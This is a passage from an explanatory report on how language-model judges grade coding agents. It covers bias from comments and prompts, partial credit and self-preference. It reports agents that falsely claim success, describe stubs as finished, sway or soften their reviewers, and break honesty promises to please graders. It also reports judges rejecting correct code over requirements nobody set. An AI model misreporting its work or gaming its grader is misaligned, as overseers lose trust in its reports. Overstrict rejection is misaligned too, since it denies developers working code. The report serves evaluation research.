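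The misleading descriptions show most clearly that judges treat comments as evidence. GPT-4o rejected many more correct solutions when the comments described a different problem from the one the code solved. The docstring in `get_rate`, by contrast, describes the requested behaviour, but the code below it doesn't provide that behaviour. A judge that relies on comments this heavily could easily be misled by it, although Moon and colleagues didn't test that combination.

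The result for variable names is harder to explain. GPT-4o accepted more solutions of both kinds when the names were random, although a preference for readable code should have made it stricter. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, acceptance rose once the random names were at least two characters long, and kept rising as the names got longer. Moon and colleagues suggest that long names look sophisticated to the judge. Alternatively, meaningless names may make faults harder to find, and the judge may accept code when it finds none. The experiment doesn't show that helpful names like `get_rate` make a judge more lenient.

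Larger amounts of unused code had a clearer effect. Gemini accepted 36.5% of the incorrect Python solutions as written and 53.4% after Moon and colleagues added eight functions that were never called. The modified solutions are a little like an agent's pull request that adds a feature without connecting it to the program. However, the added functions were working solutions to unrelated problems, and they made the code about five times as long, so length alone could explain the change.

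When asked to write test cases before scoring, Gemini accepted fewer incorrect solutions (30.3%), but also fewer correct ones, down from 79.7% to 63.8%. The "correct code" comment still raised its acceptance of incorrect solutions by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 11.7 under the original prompt.

### How a comment changes a pass rate

Teams often use judges to estimate what share of an agent's work is correct. If c is the true share, a is the share of correct work that the judge accepts and f is the share of incorrect work that it accepts, then

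measured pass rate = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Suppose that 70% of submissions are correct and the judge has GPT-4o's error rates on Python. Without the comment, the measured pass rate is 0.7 × 84.7% + 0.3 × 36.9%, or about 70%. If every submission has the comment, the rate is 0.7 × 92.2% + 0.3 × 49.0%, or about 79%. A team comparing two equally good agents would therefore see a nine-point lead for the one that habitually declares its code correct.

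The first figure looks accurate only because the errors cancel out. The judge wrongly rejects about 11% of all submissions and wrongly accepts another 11%, so almost one in six of the submissions it passes is incorrect. This balance also depends on the share of submissions that are correct. If only 30% were correct, the same judge would pass 51% of submissions without the comment and 62% with it. If stubs were as hard for the judge to detect as these contest errors, an agent that often writes stubs would therefore look much better than it is.

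### Newer judges

Two studies from 2026 tested whether information around the code still sways judges. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges 5,352 pairs of answers to coding tasks, one correct and one incorrect in each pair, and asked them to pick the better answer. They tested twelve possible sources of bias, including the order of the answers. For most of these, they attached a short note to the first answer, such as a claim that it was a refined version of the other. They added the note whether or not the first answer was correct, so a good judge would have ignored it.

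The judges were two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen3-4B, and an unspecified GPT model. The table shows how often they picked the correct answer in the code-generation tasks, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Note on the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder, correct answer first | Qwen2.5-Coder, correct answer second | Qwen3, correct answer first | Qwen3, correct answer second | GPT, correct answer first |
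|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% | 80.0% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 76.4% | 66.9% | 88.9% |
| Refined version | 86.9% | 16.8% | 76.7% | 65.5% | 89.2% |
| Long and highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 57.6% | 80.2% | 70.0% |
| From the judge's own model family | 63.5% | 46.2% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 79.9% |

With the note about a confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder picked the first answer about 90% of the time, whether or not it was correct. The effects on the GPT model were smaller, but still around nine or ten points. The apparent improvements in some of the GPT model's scores probably aren't real, because Zhao and colleagues tested it only with the correct answer first, and the same notes lowered both Qwen models' accuracy when the correct answer came second. Qwen3 gave a usable verdict only about 44% of the time, and its percentages exclude the other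 responses.

The GPT model was easier to distract when comparing unit tests than when comparing programs. Adding a note that the correct answer included "rich formatting and engaging trivia" cut its accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%.

Asking a judge twice wouldn't reveal these problems. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder gave the same answer in both runs for 58.6% of the code-generation pairs. The figure rose to 86.1% with the note about tone, because the note biased both runs towards the same answer.

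Choosing between two answers also differs from accepting or rejecting one. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* by Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) is closer to code review in that respect, but it is about security flaws. Eight models classified code as safe or vulnerable. The main test used 435 vulnerable C and C++ samples and 435 harmless counterparts. The researchers kept the code the same and varied what the prompt said about its author, the purpose of the review, or the result of an earlier check.

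The table compares an alarming version of each statement with a reassuring one. A positive number means the model missed more of the vulnerable code after the reassuring version. Differences are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that weren't statistically significant.

| Alarming version compared with reassuring version | GPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
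| Author is a new junior developer, not a principal security engineer | −4.4 | −0.7* | +3.8 | +17.6 |
| Author is a first-time contributor, not a long-time one | +1.1* | −0.4* | 0.0* | +45.9 |
| Prompt mentions the cost of missed flaws, not of false alarms | +21.5 | +13.6 | +19.9 | +35.0 |
| Task is to find violations, not to verify compliance | +11.5 | +16.9 | +5.6 | +29.7 |
| Earlier analysis marked the code vulnerable, not safe | −9.3 | +28.1 | +4.3 | +40.9 |
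| Code failed its pre-merge security checks, not passed them | −0.5* | +10.1 | +7.8 | +20.4 |

The statement about false alarms reduced detection the most. When the prompt said that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly, the models caught on average about 25 percentage points less of the vulnerable code than with a neutral prompt. The warning about missed flaws had little effect. A company that instructs its judge not to delay developers unnecessarily could unintentionally get a similar result.

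None of the statements made the models much better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code. When the models caught more flaws, their false alarms rose by almost exactly the same amount, which Shahriar and colleagues compare to turning a volume knob. In nine cases, GPT 5.2 changed its verdict from safe to vulnerable after reading that a security expert had written the code, but it clearly identified the real flaw in only two.

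These judges were also close to guessing, since only about half of the code they flagged was vulnerable, roughly the same share as in the C and C++ code overall. Surrounding information may matter less when a judge can see the fault. The results partly support this, since the author's identity had about twice as much effect on flaws that required careful reasoning as on those with a recognisable pattern. `NotImplementedError` is easy to recognise, while the constant in `get_rate` requires some thought about exchange rates. The prompt also limited the models' explanations to ten words, which may have made their reviews more superficial.

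The studies suggest that the author's reputation now has little effect on the leading commercial models, though it still has a large effect on several open ones. The wording of the task still affects every model that Shahriar and colleagues tested, and earlier verdicts still affect most of them. GPT 5.2 is an exception, as it ignored the pre-merge checks and became less suspicious when told that an earlier analysis had found the code vulnerable. The studies used different tasks, so it is harder to say which biases have shrunk over time. Neither newer study tested the "correct code" comment again, which had the largest effect on false acceptance in the older experiment. An agent can make a similar claim in its closing message, at much greater length.

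The evidence on length is mixed. Extra code made an older judge more lenient, but a note saying that an answer was long made the newer judges less likely to choose it. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 13 judges with those developers made while working. When developers asked for code in a chat, the judges preferred longer explanations, while the developers preferred shorter ones. In one edit to existing code, the judge chose the version with more error handling and the developer chose the other. A judge that prefers more error handling might also favor a silent fallback. But these are differences in preference, and developers don't always choose the correct code.

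### Judges that reject correct code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that language-model judges more often erred by rejecting working code than by passing faulty code. They gave five models more than 700 short Python tasks from three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a fix.

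| Judge and benchmark | What the prompt asked for | Faulty code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | Verdict | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| | Verdict and explanation | 0% | 58.5% |
| | Verdict, explanation and fix | 0% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | Verdict | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| | Verdict and explanation | 1.2% | 34.1% |
| | Verdict, explanation and fix | 0.6% | 36.0% |
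| Mistral Small 3.1, QuixBugs | Verdict | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| | Verdict and explanation | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| | Verdict, explanation and fix | 27.5% | 62.5% |

GPT-4o became much stricter when the prompt also asked for explanations and a fix. On MBPP, it made 19 false acceptances with the shortest prompt and almost none with the longest, but its false rejections rose from 184 to 451. That is at least 14 extra false rejections for each false acceptance it avoided. Asking for explanations presumably encourages the judge to look for problems, and asking for a fix suggests that there is something to fix. The most common reason given for rejecting correct code was a supposed logic error, often with no example of an input that would fail. In another 14% of cases, the judge rejected the code for not meeting a requirement that wasn't in the task.

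A strict judge can be unhelpful if it rejects too much correct code. If one submission in ten were faulty, a judge with GPT-4o's error rates on HumanEval with the longest prompt would reject all the faulty submissions, but these would make up only about 13% of its rejections. Developers who kept finding nothing wrong with the rejected code would have good reason to stop reading the judge's objections, including the correct ones.

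A judge can be too lenient and too strict at the same time. With the shortest prompt, Mistral accepted 40% of the faulty QuixBugs programs and rejected 40% of the correct ones. Longer prompts don't always make judges stricter. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 5% of the faulty QuixBugs programs when it had to explain its verdict and 30% when it also had to offer a fix, though QuixBugs has only 40 programs.

GPT-4o accepted 36.9% of the incorrect contest solutions in Moon and colleagues' experiment and 2.4% of the faulty HumanEval solutions in this one. The prompts were different, but the faults probably matter more. Many of the contest solutions were serious attempts that failed on some inputs, whereas the faulty HumanEval solutions were short, well-known functions with a bug inserted. GPT-4o may already have known the correct versions. A low rate of false acceptance on one set of faults is therefore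 weak evidence of a low rate on another, and neither set consists of stubs.

A model's verdict can also contradict its explanation. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for such contradictions and found 147 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers. In 88% of them, the verdict was that the code met the requirement, but the explanation described a fault. A program that reads only the verdict would pass this code.

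Running the code helped with the false rejections. When a judge rejected a solution and offered a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions against tests and overruled the judge if the fix was unnecessary or harmful. On HumanEval, this reduced GPT-4o's false rejections from 70.7% to 23.2% in a separate run, while its false acceptances rose from 0% to 1.8%.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

Some incorrect code passes because the judge misunderstands the task in the same way as the code's author. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write solutions to four small Python tasks. Half of each solution's score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The two highest-scoring solutions in each round became the starting point for the next.

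One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The winning solution merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the one from 3 to 4, although there is a gap between them. The judge correctly described the line that caused this error and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 solutions scored at least 0.8 overall but failed hidden tests.

When Gozel asked Opus 4.8 to write its own solution to the task, it succeeded in one of three attempts, and its answers contained versions of the same mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, succeeded all three times. When Haiku was the judge, only 4 of 96 solutions received a high score but failed the hidden tests.

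One remedy is to have the judge write its own solution first and compare the submission with it. This eliminated the problem on the interval task. On a second task, parsing durations such as "2h30m", it increased the number of faulty solutions that received high scores from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution accepted text that it should have rejected. The experiment is small, and the other two tasks had no such problem because Sonnet wrote correct code from the start.

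The method might work well on `get_rate`. A judge that had to write the function itself would probably look up the rate and then notice the constant. But people who use standard evaluation software are unlikely to get this method by default. Gozel examined 24 relevant judge configurations from eight widely used frameworks and found none that worked this way. Nine told the judge to work through the problem step by step, but the judge could already see the submitted answer.

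### Partial credit

Many judges give a score instead of a verdict, using a rubric of weighted criteria. The score can hide a stub even when the judge detects it. For example, a rubric for the invoice feature might give 40% for conversion, 20% for foreign refunds, 20% for saving the rate, and 10% each for documentation and tests. A judge that detects the unfinished refund branch but accepts everything else would give the feature 80%, which many people would read as nearly finished.

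Benchmark designers have practical reasons to give partial credit. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), four of the models earned full credit on 1.0% to 3.8% of their attempts, so counting only full passes would barely separate them. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%. When work fails an essential criterion, the benchmark uses blockers to cap the score (at 60%, for example) or gates to reduce it to zero, so that the work can't score well by meeting the other criteria.

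A blocker helps only if the grader checks its criterion correctly. If correct exchange rates were a blocker in the invoice rubric and a judge mistook 1.08 for the official rate, the cap wouldn't apply. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* gives model-judged criteria 0.85% of its total weight because of concerns about bias and reliability.

A judge's score can also fail to match its reasoning, as in some of the verdicts Jin and Chen reported. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested models on students' code from two computer-science exams that people had also graded. When an instructor's ordinary edit to the instructions conflicted with the rubric, the models' written comments still followed the rubric, but their scores did not.

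### Preference for the judge's own model family

A company that uses one model to write code may well use a related one to check it. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own text higher than its quality justified, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Some older judges showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own text more harshly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that favouritism is difficult to separate from quality in these comparisons, because a model's answers may really be better than its rivals'.

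*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how judges ranked their own answers to medical questions with how other judges ranked the same answers. Hiding the authors' names removed only about 8% of the judges' bias toward their own answers, so most of it must come from the answers themselves. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a note saying code came from the judge's own model family had almost no effect in judging code generation. Judges may respond to familiar content and style with or without a label.

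There is less evidence about code than about other text. The judges in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* all underrated the correctness of human-written functions by a wide margin. They may prefer code that looks model-written, but they may also have lacked information about the projects the human code came from. Gozel's experiment shows that models in the same family don't always make the same mistakes, since both judges were Claude models and another Claude model's intervals fooled only one of them.

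### Judges and stubs

No published experiment appears to have measured how often judges that read code without running it accept stubs. The closest is probably the experiment by Guo and colleagues described earlier, in which GPT-4.1 caught about half of the patches that lacked necessary logic. Those patches had gaps in otherwise real code, which may be harder to notice than a function that does nothing, or easier to notice than one that returns a believable number.

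To check the hidden tests, Gozel wrote 16 deliberately broken programs. Some returned precomputed answers or suppressed errors, much like a hardcoded return or a silent fallback in a stub. The tests caught 15 of the 16, but Gozel didn't show these programs to the judge, so the study doesn't show whether the judge would have passed them.

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that a judge with a detailed rubric can catch some unfinished work that tests miss. Its judge rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed tests for the reported bug, and 7.3% of those rejections were for incomplete implementation, such as fixing only some of the affected places. Some of the rejections were mistakes, including five for supposed compilation errors in patches that had already run successfully. The figures don't include any incomplete patches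 that the judge accepted.

Jin and Chen use the category "missing logic" for omissions such as a skipped check or step. When judges correctly rejected code with this kind of fault, their explanations identified the fault type 81% of the time, more often than for any other type. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes faulty code that the judges accepted. Judges may also give this explanation too readily. In one example, a digit-counting loop stopped at the wrong number, and the judge reported that the counting logic was missing.

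## What goes wrong when a grader relies on the agent's own report?

A coding agent's trajectory on a long task is full of file listings, failed commands and changes of plan, and it ends with a few fluent paragraphs about what the agent did. A grader with limited time or budget has good reason to start with those paragraphs and may read little else. Even when Luo and colleagues gave their reviewing agents the full trajectory, the reviewers read only about 10% of it.

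How badly a false report misleads a grader depends on what else the grader sees. A grader with only the report has nothing to compare it with. A grader with the whole trajectory can look for signs that the agent did the work, but it also sees the final report and the agent's earlier remarks about its progress, which can mislead it. A grader that examines the artifact doesn't need the agent's account.

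The most detailed evidence on this concerns false claims of success in customer-service tasks, not stubs in programming. These tasks are convenient to study because a program can compare the final database with the correct one.

### How often agents claim success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 trajectories from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customers' requests about flights, shop orders and phone service. The eight models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, failed 1,730 times.

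Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's closing message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" marked a false success, while "I cannot", or an offer to transfer the customer to a person, marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
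| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failures. Because the agents completed most of their tasks, the 616 false successes make up only about 6% of all conversations. They are still harmful, since a customer who believes a refund is on its way won't complain until it fails to arrive.

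In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated customer can check the result independently. Advani suggests this may discourage false claims, but treats it as a hypothesis because telecom was the only such domain and had just 15 false successes. The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Its reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

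The second benchmark, AppWorld, tests coding agents on tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and shopping. The models were older, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3. The agents finished by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they reported a result, which made their reports useless to a grader, so Advani left them out. Agents with the other two designs failed and reported a result 1,879 times, and in 1,425 of those cases (75.8%) they reported success.

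A grader would care more about what share of success reports were false. Based on the paper's counts, that share was roughly 71% for the same two designs, which reported success 2,014 times in all.

Agents falsely reported success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks, the highest share at any difficulty level, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. These agents tended to read a lot of account data without changing anything, so their logs look busy, much as a stub with a good docstring looks finished.

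### How judges score a confident failure

Advani then had five language models judge a sample of the tau2-bench trajectories, including about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Each model returned a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with its confidence in that verdict, and Advani turned these into a suspicion score.

The metric was AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. A perfect judge scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a judge below 0.5 tends to give real successes the higher suspicion scores.

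| Judge | Full trajectory | Without the closing message | Without any of the agent's messages | Full trajectory plus the official task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

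No judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt. Telling the judges to work through a checklist or to go turn by turn made little difference. Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.576 both with and without the checklist.

Advani argues that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. Part of the evidence is a comparison of false successes with honest failures. AUROC ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, so judges usually gave the honest failure the worse score, although neither agent had completed its task. Advani calls these judges "anti-correlated with truth", which goes too far, because a perfect judge of completion would fail both agents and have no reason to rank either lower. But the result does show that an agent that has failed usually gets a better score if it doesn't admit it.

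The agent's closing message accounts for only part of the judges' poor performance. Removing it raised the best judge's score only from 0.576 to 0.640. Three of the other four judges improved by between 0.004 and 0.076, and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. With around a hundred trajectories in each group, each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The judges also did poorly when they saw none of the agent's messages, and when they had the official specification of what the agent was supposed to do. They evidently had trouble working out from the tool calls and results whether the right changes had happened.

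A small experiment isolates the effect of wording better. Advani took runs in which the agent had failed and said so, and had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages to claim success confidently, leaving the tool calls unchanged. In one case, an agent that had said it couldn't process a refund without manual approval now told the customer that the refund had gone through. As judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%).

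The AppWorld results don't show whether judges can tell finished work from unfinished work, because every agent in that test had failed. The test measured how well judges could tell which of these agents had claimed success. The judges saw a list of the agent's calls to the apps, in some versions together with the task instruction, and the best AUROC was 0.54.

### A word-counting detector

Much simpler classifiers did better than the judges on tau2-bench. Advani trained them on the words and word pairs in trajectories with known outcomes, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in the training data. If a company had people check the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the conversations the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

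The classifier had an advantage because it learned from wording, and Advani had defined false success partly by wording. But hiding the 30 most useful words and phrases lowered AUROC by only 0.001 in an easier test, where the same tasks could appear in training. Training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. The classifier was therefore using more than the phrases that defined the labels. It still depended on each domain's vocabulary, and its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

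The labels can also be wrong because a phrase such as "has been" doesn't show which action the agent claims to have completed. If an agent changes one reservation, correctly reports that change, and forgets a second, the task fails and the message contains "has been changed". Advani's rule would label this a false success even though the sentence is true. If the manual checks are right, such cases can't be very common, since the checks confirmed 92 of 100 false-success labels. The rule may also have missed false successes among the 361 ambiguous failures.

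All of these judges were released in 2024 or 2025, and the tau2-bench tasks involve no programming, so the numbers can't be applied to pull requests. Gong and colleagues counted mismatched pull request descriptions, the closest comparison in code, but didn't test how judges responded to them.

### A satisfied customer and an unfinished task

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) describes a retail case from the same benchmark in which a simulated customer wanted all pending T-shirt orders changed to purple, small, V-neck and polyester. The agent confirmed the customer's identity, listed the available options and reported that "both modifications" were complete, but it had failed to change one of the pending orders. The customer left satisfied. Three human raters gave the conversation an average of 5.5 out of 7, and a language-model judge that could also see the tool calls gave it 7.

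The agent made 12 of the 13 tool calls it should have made. A log has no entry for a call that was never made, just as a diff has no line for a missing edit. To catch the fault, the judge would have had to list the pending orders and look for a change to each one. In another example, the fault was visible in the text. A tutor worked out that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330. The student rated the conversation 10 out of 10, but a judge gave it 1 out of 7.

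Bodhwani and colleagues also measured how well satisfaction predicts success. The three raters found 40 of 150 conversations satisfying, and the agent had failed in 23 of those (57.5%). The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so the raters' satisfaction did not predict whether the agent had done the task. This isn't quite a test of human judgement, because the raters saw only the conversation and were told to rate how the service felt.

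The researchers deliberately stopped one version of the agent after six steps. It completed none of its tasks, yet raters gave it an average of 4.64 out of 7, compared with 4.15 for the standard version. With so few conversations per version, the difference may be chance, but the raters clearly didn't notice much wrong. Each step looked helpful, and they couldn't see that the work had then stopped.

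Judges given more information did better. The table compares two ways of using a language-model judge on a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, in which agents failed 40.2% of the time. The first is close to grading from the agent's report alone.

| What the judge saw and rated | Failures among conversations it approved | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only, rated for how it felt to the customer | 32.7% | 0.49 |
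| The conversation, tool calls and customer's goal, rated for following policy and resolving the task | 20.0% | 0.73 |

The second result seems to contradict Advani's study, where no judge scored above 0.65. Bodhwani and colleagues used a newer judge (Claude Opus 4.8) and a more detailed rubric, either of which could have helped. But their test was also easier because it included every kind of failure, and an agent that openly gives up is easy to mark as failed. Advani's main score covered only failures that the agent had presented as successes.

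Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that what a judge can see matters more than how capable it is. Their comparison can't establish that, because the two judges also answered different questions. A judge that saw the tool calls but rated only the customer's feelings might have done no better than the first judge. Even the judge with the fuller view was wrong about one in five of the conversations it approved.

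### What developers report about their own models

AI developers now check for false claims of completion before they release a model, and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that in an automated audit the model was less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it had completed a task. The card's executive summary doesn't give a rate, so a team can't use it to estimate how many of its own agent's reports are false.

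According to the same summary, however, the model was more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. A model can evidently improve on one kind of honesty while getting worse on another, so a general claim that it is more honest is weak evidence that its final reports are accurate.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) found that agents in its tests often claimed to have reviewed every file when they hadn't. It also reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in the model's coding traffic. That shows the behaviour occurs outside artificial tests, but not how often.

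They also quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents, the helper agents it assigns parts of a task to, without verifying them. If a subagent wrote the `get_rate` stub and described it as finished, the main agent could repeat that claim in good faith and give the user a false report.

Smyth and colleagues cite a study in which Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions of ordinary coding-agent use. Of the episodes of misaligned behaviour found in those sessions, 22.58% were inaccurate self-reporting.

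### Why training can favour confident reports

A grader that rewards claims of success can also make false claims more common. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If a failed attempt scores higher when the model confidently reports success than when it admits the failure, training makes false reports of success more likely. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

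A simple calculation shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks, and a judge accepts all the finished work and rejects every failure that the agent admits. Suppose also that the judge accepts 24% of failures when the agent claims success, a rate borrowed from Advani's rewriting experiment. If the agent admits all its failures, its pass rate is 60%. If it always claims success, the rate is

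60% + 40% × 24% = 69.6%

The agent gains almost ten points without doing any more work. It would also outscore an honest agent that completes 65% of its tasks, so a team choosing by the judge's score would pick the worse agent.

One obvious response is to punish false claims. Let accepted work earn 1 point, an admitted failure 0, and a rejected claim of success −k. If the judge accepts a share f of false claims, then a false claim earns on average

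f − (1 − f) × k

An honest admission is the better choice only when the penalty k is greater than f / (1 − f), where f is the chance of fooling the judge. If f is 24%, a penalty of about a third of a point is enough. If f is 80%, the penalty has to be more than 4 points. A judge that is easily fooled therefore needs very heavy penalties. But judges also reject correct work, and an agent that loses 4 points whenever the judge wrongly rejects a finished feature could learn to report failure on work it has completed.

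Developers can use a grader to choose between agents without training them. Bodhwani and colleagues found that when two agents had clearly different success rates, their main judge preferred the worse one less than 1% of the time. When the rates were within ten percentage points, it preferred the worse one 31% of the time, with a wide uncertainty range (12% to 50%). The study didn't show that confident reports caused these errors. But developers often have to choose between similar versions of an agent, where even a modest preference for confident reports could decide the result.

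### Signs of the incentive in real models

If the argument is right, models will become better at appearing to succeed than at succeeding, especially on work that is hard to check. Ryan Greenblatt reports this impression of current models in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and bases the account mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

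One of the examples is close to a stub. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make it interruptible at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add the interruptions or test anything, and the existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". A reader could easily mistake that for a careful design decision.

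Reports like this sometimes misled AI reviewers too. Greenblatt often had a second agent check the first one's work and found that this helped, but the first agent's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer that unfinished work was complete, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. When a reviewer did notice a gap, the first agent would often call it future work or a documented limitation, and many reviewers accepted the excuse. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews.

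Asking the agent directly often worked better than relying on its report. When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said immediately that it hadn't. The agent had this information but had left it out of its report. A grader can easily ask the same question, but the answer is still only the agent's own claim, and training could make that answer less reliable too.

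The essay is one experienced user's account and doesn't measure how common the behaviour is. Greenblatt often gives agents very hard, loosely specified tasks and leaves them to work alone for long periods, and expects much less of the behaviour when a programmer works closely with an agent on ordinary software. Greenblatt guesses that the cause is training that rewards the wrong things on hard-to-check tasks. The essay put the chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%.

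*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports experiments on a related question, whether models act on what they believe a grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

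Each copy then did coding tasks in which it had to either keep an explicit promise of honesty or break the promise to complete the task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was far more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. It broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents in which graders rewarded completion, but it had done so about as often before it saw any documents. The large change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. This is partly good news for the incentive argument, because it suggests that a model like this would behave more honestly if it believed that graders rewarded honesty. But it might do so only for as long as it believed that.

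Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, such as double quotation marks or defensive code, over those of users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat its grader raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

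The o3 versions weren't finished products, and safety training might have reduced the effect in them. The experiments also didn't measure whether the models falsely reported work as complete. Nor did they compare training with graders that read reports to training with graders that check the artifact. That comparison would test the incentive argument directly. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, score one by its reports and the other by its code, and count the stubs each copy describes as finished.

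## Do graders that can open files and run code do better?

A tool-using judge can use the feature and look at the result, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's report or work out from the text what the code would do.

For the invoice feature, such a judge might start by turning the request into requirements, such as converting each currency at that day's official rate. It then searches the project for the code responsible, which leads it to `get_rate`, and picks a check that finished and unfinished code would answer differently:

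```python
get_rate("EUR", date(2026, 3, 2))   # returns 1.08
get_rate("JPY", date(2026, 3, 2))   # returns 1.08
```

A euro and a yen can't both be worth $1.08, so the judge can reject the function without knowing either official rate. It can find the other faults by requesting a euro refund, making `save_rate` fail and exporting a euro invoice.

But the judge still has to choose these checks. If it calls `get_rate` only with euros, it gets a believable rate and may stop testing the function.

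### What the tools add

An experiment in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) made the idea well known. Three coding agents running GPT-4o attempted 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three experts spent 86.5 hours deciding which requirements the agents had met, including long debates to settle disagreements.

The tool-using judge followed fixed steps. It mapped the project, located the files relevant to a requirement, read them, and decided whether the agent had met the requirement. When it had the trajectory, it also pulled the relevant passages from it. It could open code, images and documents, but it had no step for running the code, so it couldn't have called `get_rate`.

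On work by OpenHands, one of the coding agents, this judge agreed with the experts on about 90% of requirements. A judge without these steps agreed on 60%, or 71% when it had the trajectory. The published totals also make it possible to work out which kind of mistake each judge made on OpenHands' work:

| Judge | Unmet requirements it accepted | Met requirements it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, no trajectory | 7% | 83% |
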